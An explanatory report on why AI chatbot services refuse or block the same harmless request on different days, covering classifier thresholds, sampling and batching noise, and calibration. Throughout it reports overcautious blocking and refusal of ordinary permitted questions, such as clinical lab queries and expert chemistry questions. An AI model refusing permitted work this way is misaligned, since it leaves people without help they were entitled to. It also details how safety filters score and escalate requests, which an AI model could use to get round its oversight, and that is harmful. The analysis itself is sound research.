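# Day-to-day instability of moderation decisions in production AI services

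## How an AI service decides whether to answer a request

Companies that run AI chatbots check users' requests and the chatbot's replies for possible harm. These checks lead to a moderation decision, which is to answer the request, refuse it, block it, or hand it to another model. A service may answer a harmless question one day and refuse or block the same question the next, and the user has little information about why.

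Suppose that on Monday a nurse asks a chatbot about a patient whose blood test shows 2.6 ng/mL of digoxin, a heart drug that becomes poisonous not far above the useful dose. The nurse wants to know whether a sample taken two hours after the tablet could give a misleadingly high reading, and the chatbot explains that it could. On Tuesday the nurse pastes the same question into a new conversation to show a colleague, and the service blocks it.

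This nurse is a fictional example of a real problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives interpreting lab results as an example of the everyday questions that the company's safeguards would interrupt far less often from then on.

### The path of one request

Services differ in their details, but the documentation of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI has enough in common to sketch a typical path.

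The account that sends the nurse's question can affect whether it gets an answer, even before the service checks the question itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets activity thresholds for the models it rates as most capable in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a user whose traffic exceeds those thresholds can lose access for a time, or the whole organisation can lose access if the customer's software doesn't label its users individually. A hospital is unlikely to run a ward chatbot on those models, but an earlier version of an OpenAI help page described a broader measure for two of its GPT-5.6 models. After a run of risky-looking requests, every request from the account could face extra checks for a while, whatever the topic. The current version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, mentions only that an extra check may delay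 or withhold an answer.

Next a safety classifier, a smaller automated system, scores the question for possible harm. Its input often includes more than what the nurse typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, attached files, search results and content from connected services.

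If the question passes, the main model begins its reply, but it may still decline because of its training, without any filter being involved. It can also answer in part. OpenAI trained GPT-5 toward what it calls safe-completions, an approach that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on judging the user's intent. Such a model might tell the nurse that timing affects the reading but leave out the figures.

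While the model writes, another classifier scores the text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this for Azure, the cloud through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Azure can send an answer in segments and stop when the filter detects disallowed content, so the nurse might see half a paragraph and then nothing. A developer can also ask for several answers to one request, and the filter may stop one of them while allowing the others. Microsoft also says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it, which could be why the nurse got an answer on Monday.

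### What the user sees

A refusal here means an ordinary reply in which the model declines in its own words. A block comes from a separate filter and usually appears as a notice or an error message. Microsoft Azure, for example, returns an error that names the category of harm behind the block.

With a fallback, the nurse still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic uses fallbacks on Fable 5, and wrote at launch that the model's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. Earlier, a Fable 5 safeguard had changed answers without any visible sign. Anthropic apologised for it in June 2026 and turned it into a visible fallback, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. To the nurse, an invisible safeguard like that would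 look like an unexplained drop in the quality of the chatbot's answers.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a "refusal" signal in the company's programming interface means that a classifier stopped the response, which this report calls a block. The model's own refusals come back as ordinary text. Developers who count "refusal" signals are therefore counting blocks and missing refusals. Blocks also arrive as successful responses, so software that watches only for errors will miss them.

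A fallback can also fail for reasons unrelated to the question. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if a developer has set up a fallback and the second model is overloaded, the interface returns the original refusal. The same question might therefore get a weaker answer at six in the morning and no answer at noon.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's flag takes effect when its score is above a set threshold. *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for its Gemini models, gives an example in which a user who has stubbed a toe in the dark asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe. The filter gives the answer a harassment probability of about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Google counts both this probability and the answer's severity score as medium. The sample program uses the strictest setting, so the filter blocks the answer. The same answer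 would go through on the setting that blocks only high scores.

Hardly anyone would call that request harmful, so the block is a false positive, meaning that a classifier flagged a harmless request. Providers can't eliminate false positives just by setting the threshold more carefully. As Mike Loukides, a technology writer at O'Reilly, points out, a classifier is guaranteed to catch everything dangerous only if it rejects every request, and to avoid false positives only if it lets every request through.

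Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin makes false positives harder to count. Writing about the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defined them as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin, but its biology announcement counted very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. The wider definition is the useful one for the nurse, who gets no answer in either case.

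Small changes can alter the decision on a borderline request because its score is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70 and the digoxin question scores 0.69, raising the score or lowering the threshold by 0.02 would block the question. A request for a birthday poem that scores 0.03 would still be answered after a much larger shift. The digoxin question is plausibly borderline because it lies near toxicology, a field in which Fable 5 still passes requests to a weaker model. If that is right, instability mostly affects people whose ordinary work borders on a sensitive subject, and most other users would rarely notice it.

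### How the layers add up

Each layer that can stop a request on its own adds false positives. Call the shares of harmless requests that three layers wrongly stop p1, p2 and p3. If the layers err independently, a harmless request survives all three with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3), and the combined false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3).

Suppose the input classifier wrongly stops 1% of a hospital's harmless questions, the model wrongly refuses 2%, and the output classifier wrongly stops 0.5%. The formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995, or about 3.5%. Rates this small nearly add up, so three layers that each look tolerable lose about 35 questions in a thousand. (The formula doesn't fit a design in which a first check merely passes suspicious exchanges to a stricter second one, as in the two-stage classifier that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*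 describes. There both stages have to flag a request before the service stops it.)

Real layers don't err independently. The same few words in a question about a toxic level of a drug may raise the input score, make the model cautious and raise the output score. Safety engineers know this problem from physical systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, warns that you can't infer the combined effect of several barriers from their number, because a common cause can defeat more than one. Buying the second layer from another company may not help much. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors agreed on a majority of the cases where both were wrong.

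The hospital's combined rate therefore depends on how much the layers' failures overlap. If the layers always failed on the same questions, the total would be 2%, the rate of the worst layer. If they never did, it would be 3.5%, the sum of their rates. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) works through an example with two steps of an AI security agent that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail in 9.75% of cases; with the correlation found in the study's data, the figure is about 8.3%. Both steps fail together in about 1.7% of cases, against 0.25% under independence. These are errors in an agent's work, not moderation decisions, so only the direction of the effect, a lower combined rate, carries over, and even that isn't guaranteed. The same paper constructs a case in which every pair of errors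 is positively correlated but the combined rate is 0.96, above the 0.875 expected under independence.

A question that is borderline for one layer is likely to be borderline for the others. This overlap lowers the share of questions the service stops on average, but makes it more likely to stop the nurse's question. If each of the three layers has an independent 10% chance of stopping the digoxin question on any given try, the service stops it 27% of the time, which the hospital-wide figure of 3.5% does not show.

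### Four explanations for Tuesday's block

The decision may differ between Monday and Tuesday by chance, even if nothing was changed. The model might word its answer a little differently on Tuesday, and the new wording might score 0.71, or the output filter might have been down on Monday. Anthropic tells developers that re-sending a stopped request to the same model usually ends in another stop, which is some evidence that chance isn't the usual explanation. But this advice covers all stopped requests, many of which presumably score far above the threshold, so it is weak evidence about borderline ones.

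The provider may instead have changed the threshold. If it lowered the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 overnight, the digoxin question would still score 0.69, but the service would now block it.

The provider may also have replaced the classifier, or the rule behind it, so that the same words now score 0.74. Such a change can also help the nurse, as the August update to Fable 5 did. Google states that it doesn't update the configurable content filter for a model version it has already released, so a customer who stays on one version of Gemini can rule out updates to that filter as the cause. A new model version may bring a new filter.

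The last possibility is that Tuesday's question reached a different system, or the same system with different hidden input. The nurse may have picked another model, and Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The hospital may reach Claude through another company's cloud, and Anthropic indicated that the August classifier would arrive there later than in its own products. Account details can also affect the decision. Anthropic says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" on its Opus models, and OpenAI applies different boundaries to users under 18. Finally, if a developer has turned fallbacks on, Anthropic keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour after a flag, so a later question can go straight to that weaker model without a new decision.

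Users have difficulty telling these apart. Loukides had a Claude routine that read about a dozen technology news sites each day and wrote a digest. It ran for a couple of months, then stopped with a notice that the safeguards of Sonnet 5, another Claude model, had flagged the message. Claude suggested that the cause was a description of one site that mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits, so Loukides changed the description. The old session kept failing, even on unrelated tasks, but a new session worked, which is consistent with a classifier that scores the whole conversation. But if the original description had been in the routine from the start, something else must also have changed to make the routine fail when it did, perhaps the threshold, the classifier or that day's news. Loukides had no way to find out which.

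### Noise, drift and strictness

A flip is a pair of different decisions on the same request, such as an answer on Monday and a block on Tuesday. Noise refers to flips that occur by chance while the system stays unchanged. Drift is a change over time in the probability that the service blocks a given request. A moved threshold or a new classifier causes drift, at least for requests near the boundary between answering and blocking. A hidden input, such as a file in the conversation, can look like drift to one user even though the service treats everyone else as before.

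If the service blocks a question with probability q on each try, with no drift and each try independent of the last, two tries have different outcomes with probability 2q(1 − q). This is about 2% when q is 0.01 or 0.99, and it peaks at 50% when q is 0.5.

A single flip is only weak evidence of drift. If q stays at 0.3 all week, the probability of an answer followed by a block is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If q jumps overnight from 0.02 to 0.9, the probability is 0.98 × 0.9, or 88%. The nurse's experience is therefore about four times as likely under that particular jump as under steady noise. But if such jumps are much rarer than borderline questions, noise is still the more likely explanation.

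Instability is also separate from strictness. A service that blocks one harmless question in ten, always the same ones, is strict but perfectly stable. A service that blocks each harmless question at random with a probability of 2% blocks a fifth as many, but about 4% of questions asked twice get two different decisions. The nurse can learn what the strict service won't answer and look those things up elsewhere, but can't predict what the lenient one will block.

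Loosening a filter can make it less predictable. If a provider lowers q for the digoxin question from 0.9 to 0.5, the nurse gets an answer far more often, but the chance that two tries have different outcomes rises from 18% to 50%.

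## Random variation when nothing has been changed

A nurse can ask the same question on Monday and Tuesday and get an answer the first day and a block the second, even though the service hasn't changed. Most of this variation comes from randomness in how a language model picks its words, and a smaller part comes from rounding errors on busy servers.

### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a number z to every token that could come next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

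P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random, using these probabilities.

Suppose the reply to the digoxin question can start with only two tokens, "Yes", which leads to an answer, and "Sorry", which leads to a refusal. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 60% and 40%. Lowering the temperature makes the reply more consistent by favoring the more likely token. The probabilities become 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 88% and 12% at 0.2. At zero, the software stops drawing at random and always takes the more likely token, so the nurse always gets an answer. If "Sorry" were the more likely token, lowering the temperature would make refusals more frequent, and at zero the nurse would always get one.

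The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software draws the same tokens. A chat service normally uses a new seed for every reply, so the software may draw different tokens on the nurse's second attempt.

### Why temperature zero still varies

The same question often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where no random draw is left, because computers round. They store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

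Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the sums, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. At a quiet hour a kernel might split one of the nurse's sums into four parts, and at a busy hour it might add everything in one go. The results differ in their last digits, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

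Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same bits each time. This counts against the common explanation that replies vary because the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also repeat its replies if it received the same set of requests again. But a user can't control who else is using the service, so the variation looks random to them.

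The lab measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The lab then wrote "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical.

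Most changes in wording leave the substance of the reply the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text of the reply changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Refusals seem to follow the same pattern. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12–58% of responses were identical across repeated runs at temperature zero, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases.

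Even that range may be too high, since another model usually does the labelling and makes its own mistakes. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran small models at temperature zero under different batch conditions and then read 63 apparent flips by hand. Only 17 were real, which brought the estimated rate down to about 0.16%. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases, and 22 flipped with standard software but none with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that batching causes such flips in small models, though the cases were picked because they had flipped before.

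A single request can have a high rate even when the average is low. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), GPT-5.1 Chat at temperature zero refused to score the same pseudo-scientific claim about human genetics in 6 of 20 attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether batching was the reason. In a later round of the study, the model refused in 3 of 20 attempts. A gap at least that large would occur about 45% of the time even if the refusal rate were constant, so it is weak evidence of drift.

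### The price of identical output

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use some shortcuts that suit a particular batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, one chip produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and improving one kernel cut this to 42. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The mode also let users set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable above temperature zero. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging.

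Live services have another reason to avoid guaranteeing repeatable replies. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable reply, so the whole batch had to run on the slower kernels. This cut the server's output by 56%.

The slowdown from running models deterministically has since shrunk considerably. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two popular programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, with the highest figures on overloaded servers. Their own method takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is chosen. *BlockLock* (2026) instead holds the shape of the batch constant, which adds an overhead of 5.4–6.9%.

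If these figures hold at the scale of a commercial service, speed is no longer a strong reason to tolerate this noise. But the service would also have to fix the seed or run at temperature zero, since otherwise the sampling would still vary. Even then, only identical requests would get identical replies. If the service adds the date to every conversation, the nurse's question on Tuesday is a different request from Monday's.

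### A consistent filter can still give random decisions

The nurse's block came from a filter. Even an output filter with no randomness of its own can block a question on one attempt and allow it on another, because the model samples the answer that the filter scores. Suppose the model's answer to the digoxin question contains no figures 50% of the time and scores 0.55, gives the normal range 30% of the time and scores 0.66, and also gives the toxic level the remaining 20% of the time and scores 0.73. A filter with a threshold of 0.70 would then block the question 20% of the time. In general, the probability of a block is the total probability of the answers that score above the threshold.

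How much random variation matters depends on whether a service tends to block the question or the answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) gives a rough idea for one service, whose safeguards blocked 305 medical exam questions. In 266 cases the response was empty, which suggests that the filter acted before the model had written anything. The other 39 responses contained clinical reasoning that the filter had cut off. If that reading is right, the wording of the answer could have mattered in only about 13% of the blocks. This would fit Anthropic's advice that a re-sent request is usually stopped again.

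A model's sampled replies can also reach an input filter, because in a longer conversation they become part of the next input. *Azure OpenAI API* (Gavranović, 2025), an April 2025 post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, may describe an example. A user of an assistant that schedules automatic reports turned on daily reports, turned them off again and then wrote "Can you enable it now, but each 10th in the month". Sometimes this worked, and at other times Azure's filter blocked it as a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules), although the same filter rated the text "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

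The assistant ran at a temperature of 0.5, so its two earlier replies may have differed slightly between conversations, and the filter may have scored a different text each time. Gavranović's software also added instructions and context that the post doesn't show, and these may have varied too. A moderator on the site replied that jailbreak detection is probabilistic and can flag a message once and let it pass another time. That doesn't explain the variation, because a classifier that outputs a probability can output the same one every time for the same text. The moderator also advised logging the full text of each request, which is needed to find the cause.

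Some filters add randomness of their own. A provider can use a general language model as a judge that reads a request and gives a verdict. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) sent unchanged cases to such judges again, and the verdicts flipped in 4.0–8.6% of cases. None of the verdicts from Llama Guard 3, a purpose-built safety classifier, flipped in the part of the test where it was rerun. Jev, a model specialised in decisions, flipped on at most 1.0% of cases.

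Most of these flips probably occur on borderline requests, like the digoxin question, whose scores are close to the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev five times over the same grading tasks, and its verdict changed only where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Grading isn't moderation, but the same should hold for any score that varies slightly around a fixed value.

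*BELLS-O* (2026) ran moderation filters five times each, mostly at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.0074. Individual decisions can still change when accuracy is stable, and a provider that looks only at averages would miss this. If ten harmless requests go from answered to blocked and ten others go from blocked to answered, accuracy stays the same, but 20 users get a different decision.

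### How repeated attempts add up

The formula for two tries, 2p(1 − p) with p as the chance of a block on each try, extends to any number of tries n. The chance that all n end in a block is pⁿ, and the chance that none do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The user therefore sees both outcomes at least once with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a service blocks a question one time in ten, independently each time, a nurse who asks it once a day for two weeks (ten working days) has about a 65% chance of seeing both an answer and a block.

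| Chance of a block on each try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 42% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. That is roughly true of attempts in new conversations, but not of a second attempt in the same conversation, where the input to both the model and the filter may include the first attempt and its result.

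The table also shows why flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. A study that sends each request 20 times will find many more flips than one that sends it twice, even on the same system. The average block rate limits how often two tries can disagree. If a hospital's chatbot blocks 3.5% of harmless questions, at most 2 × 0.035 × 0.965, or 6.8%, of questions asked twice can get different decisions through noise. The share is that high only if every question has the same 3.5% chance of being blocked.

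### Larsen's test of open models

The most detailed measurement of noise in refusals comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; revised October 2026). Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model got each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusing, complying or partly complying.

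Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses, which covered five seeds at each of four temperatures. This overstates the noise that users of a service would see, because a service usually keeps to one temperature. Across the five seeds, the label changed for 5–12% of prompts at a temperature of zero and for 13–24% at 1.0.

Larsen also gives each prompt a stability index, the share of its 20 responses with the most common label. If a model refuses 16 times, complies in part three times and complies fully once, the index is 16/20, or 0.8. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which was true of 7–12% of prompts. So most of the prompts that flipped still got the same label in at least 16 of 20 responses.

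Part of the instability comes from the labels. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and 17.8% did when partial answers counted as compliance. Which figure matters to a user depends on whether a partial answer is useful. The judge's labelling was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature zero, but the judge labelled the responses inconsistently for 9 of them. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero were therefore judge errors. For Llama, the judge made this error on only 1 of 643 such prompts.

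The share of judge errors could be much larger, since this check can catch them only where all five responses match exactly. About three quarters of Kadadekar's apparent flips turned out not to be flips when read carefully, and Larsen had no human reader. The 5–12% at temperature zero is therefore probably an upper estimate. The rise with temperature is harder to attribute to judge error, because the same judge labelled the responses at every temperature.

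Requests involving copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Their average index was 0.57, and 89% of the 112 prompts in this group were unstable. One of them drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Prompts about self-harm had an average index of 0.99, and none was unstable, though there were only 15 of them. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the groups are rough. The suggested explanation is that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. If so, decisions should also vary in other areas where the rules are vague, perhaps including questions about toxic doses when the model can't tell whether the user is a nurse.

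However, none of these prompts was harmless, the models are small by current standards, and the study didn't include a production filter. Larsen's results show that refusals can vary randomly and that temperature matters, but the percentages don't apply to a nurse using a commercial chatbot.

### Harmless requests on current models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) comes closer to the nurse's situation. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,063 prompts to six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at their default settings. Most of the prompts came from collections of harmless requests that look unsafe, and the rest were on controversial topics. The models refused 4,518 of the 42,378 requests. Jordan then sent each refused prompt four more times to the model that had refused it, each time in a new conversation.

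In 399 of the 4,518 cases, or about 9%, the four new tries included both refusals and non-refusals. There were 144 such cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 105 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 for Claude Opus 5 and 9 for GPT-5.6 sol. These counts can't be used to rank the models by stability, because a model that refuses fewer prompts also has fewer chances to give mixed results.

The 9% figure is probably too low. Jordan's count leaves out prompts that a model refused once and then answered four times in a row, even though the model's decision changed. Four tries also miss many prompts that get inconsistent decisions. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, the formula gives only a 34% chance that four tries will show both outcomes. And Jordan didn't repeat the prompts that a model answered the first time, some of which it would have refused on another day.

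Labelling errors could shift the figure in the opposite direction. Two models judged every reply, and a human reader agreed with their joint verdict in 91% of the cases checked. The 9% disagreement rate is as large as the effect itself. But the checked replies were mostly chosen because they were hard to judge, so the overall error rate should be lower.

Some flips occur on questions that hardly anyone would call dangerous. When Jordan asked Opus 5 which advertising agency it thought was most complacent about problems it had known about for years, the model refused three times out of four. At that rate, two people who each asked once would get different decisions 37.5% of the time.

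The test sets consist of prompts likely to cause trouble, so mixed results should be much rarer in ordinary use. Jordan also excluded blocks by the providers' filters from these counts, so the 399 cases show noise in the models' own refusals. The noise that filters add on current services remains largely unmeasured.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows how hard it is to measure random variation from outside. In September 2026, Desyatirikov asked Claude models thousands of times to copy a 40-digit number and then name one of four fruits. By Desyatirikov's count, Fable 5.1 refused 44% of these requests, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 refused none. If each request had a 44% chance of refusal, two tries would disagree 49% of the time. But the requests weren't exact repeats, since each contained a different random code and the numbers varied in their last digit. In the first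 round, refusals ranged from 78 for one final digit to 177 for another. Some of the apparent randomness is therefore a consistent reaction to tiny differences in the text, and the nurse could trigger the same kind of reaction by typing 2.7 instead of 2.6.

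## Moved thresholds

A lower threshold could also explain Tuesday's block, even if the model and the classifier stayed the same.

### The price of catching more

Lowering a threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 1,000 harmful ones. Its classifier blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, or 5,000, and misses 50 of the harmful ones. After the provider lowers the threshold, the classifier misses 20 harmful requests but blocks 0.10% of the harmless ones, or 10,000. The change stops 30 more harmful requests a day and blocks 5,000 more harmless ones, about 167 for each additional harmful request stopped.

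The provider's dashboard shows only a small drop in the share of harmless requests that get through, from 99.95% to 99.90%, but the service now blocks 5,000 requests a day that it would have answered last week.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a miss is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, F the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking does less damage than answering when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, that is, when

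p > F / (F + M).

If letting a harmful request through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Nearly all the requests just above either threshold are harmless, so a provider that fears a catastrophe will knowingly block people like the nurse.

### Why providers move the line

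A more capable model raises M, because it would give a malicious user more help. Anthropic made the safety margin on Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It initially blocked almost all biology queries because, it wrote, the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 attributes a wider margin in cybersecurity to the model's greater skills in that area, although the company expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

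New threats also lead providers to flag more requests. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier and accepted that it would flag routine coding and debugging more often. Lowering a threshold takes less time than training a classifier, so it is an obvious stopgap.

Complaints push providers to loosen thresholds, because they show that wrong blocks do more harm than the provider had assumed. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes her complaint and Anthropic's admission that the guardrails were "still stricter than would be ideal". Two months later, Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by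 about 85%.

Anthropic made both the June and August changes by retraining a classifier, and it hasn't explained how much of Fable 5.1's wider margin comes from the threshold. These cases are therefore good evidence of why a provider wants to change what its classifier flags, but not of how often it does so by changing the threshold alone.

### Calibrating to a flag rate

A score of 0.70 means little by itself, so developers often run the classifier on a fixed collection of ordinary conversations and set the threshold to flag a chosen share of them. If the target is 0.1% and the collection has 100,000 conversations, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score. With only 10,000 conversations, it goes just below the tenth highest, and a different sample could move it noticeably.

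Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used several limits at once. They had trained two filters for Anthropic, one for requests and one for answers, on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution". They then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most harmful requests within three limits on false positives:

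- at most 0.5 percentage points more than without the filters on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more than without the filters on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

An earlier prototype had no such limits. Its developers prioritized catching harm in both its design and its thresholds, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

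Calibration fixes the flag rate only for the reference conversations. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations are about chemistry or medicine, and the filter flags 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or about 0.1%. If exam season raises the share of chemistry and medicine to 3%, the overall rate doubles to about 0.2%, even though the filter treats each question as before.

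The provider can then keep either its threshold or its flag rate constant. If it leaves the threshold alone, the digoxin question gets the same decision as before and only the total number of flags changes. If it raises the threshold to bring the flag rate back to 0.1%, then lowers it after the exams, the nurse's question may go from blocked to answered and back again because other users were revising chemistry.

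### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic built and calibrated a later version of these filters. It begins with a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activations into a score for harm. The model computes these activations anyway while it writes, so the probe costs almost nothing and can check all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange, meaning the request and the answer so far, to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores:

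z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

These scores are logits, so 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm and higher scores mean harm is more likely. Suppose the service blocks anything above 0. If the probe gives the digoxin exchange a score of 1 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is −0.35 and the nurse gets an answer. If the classifier gives it −1 instead, the final score is 0.10 and the service blocks the exchange.

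Users notice the final threshold rather than the threshold for escalation, which can be low because escalating an exchange takes some computing time but doesn't by itself block it. In the test on live traffic, only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

The probe produces a new score after every token. Because a single alarming word might otherwise stop the answer, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, and in use the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. If one token scores 10 and the 15 around it each score −4, the plain average is about −3.1, well on the harmless side. So an answer that mentions a toxic level once should be less likely to trigger the probe than one that discusses toxic levels for a whole paragraph.

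The researchers compared four systems. The "last generation" had separate filters for requests and answers, while the others judged answers together with the requests.

| System | Computing cost relative to the last generation | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
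| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated both the last-generation classifier and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, both refused a smaller share, and one's refusal rate was about twice the other's. The two systems guarded different Claude models, which may have had different users. Either way, the target set on reference conversations poorly predicted the refusal rate on live traffic. The researchers don't state which target they used for the final version.

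The final version's 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. It is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it was right to flag, so the filter's false-positive rate on this traffic was probably a little lower. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the figure less precisely than the paper does, as a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

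The same summary reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 filters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Sharma and colleagues measured the increase in refusals over an unfiltered model and used other classifiers and calibration limits. Their sample was 5,000 conversations, so 0.38% amounts to about 19 of them. Compared with the previous generation in the table, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about 32%, and the two systems in between refused fewer queries than the final one. The main improvement was that the final system needed less compute. Anthropic still used the basic design in September 2026, when the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 consisted of a probe and a classifier.

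### Who gets the extra blocks

A filter with a low average false-positive rate can still block many harmless questions from one profession. Sharma and colleagues also tested their 2025 filters on harmless chemistry questions from two test sets. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on MMLU, which has school and college-level questions, and 26.05% on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions written by experts. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled the GPQA questions, those conversations would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. A research chemist asking such questions could have about one in four blocked while the overall rate stayed far below 1%.

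These old filters were meant to catch information about chemical weapons, so chemistry was the hardest subject for them. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching as much harmful content. In the later work, however, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

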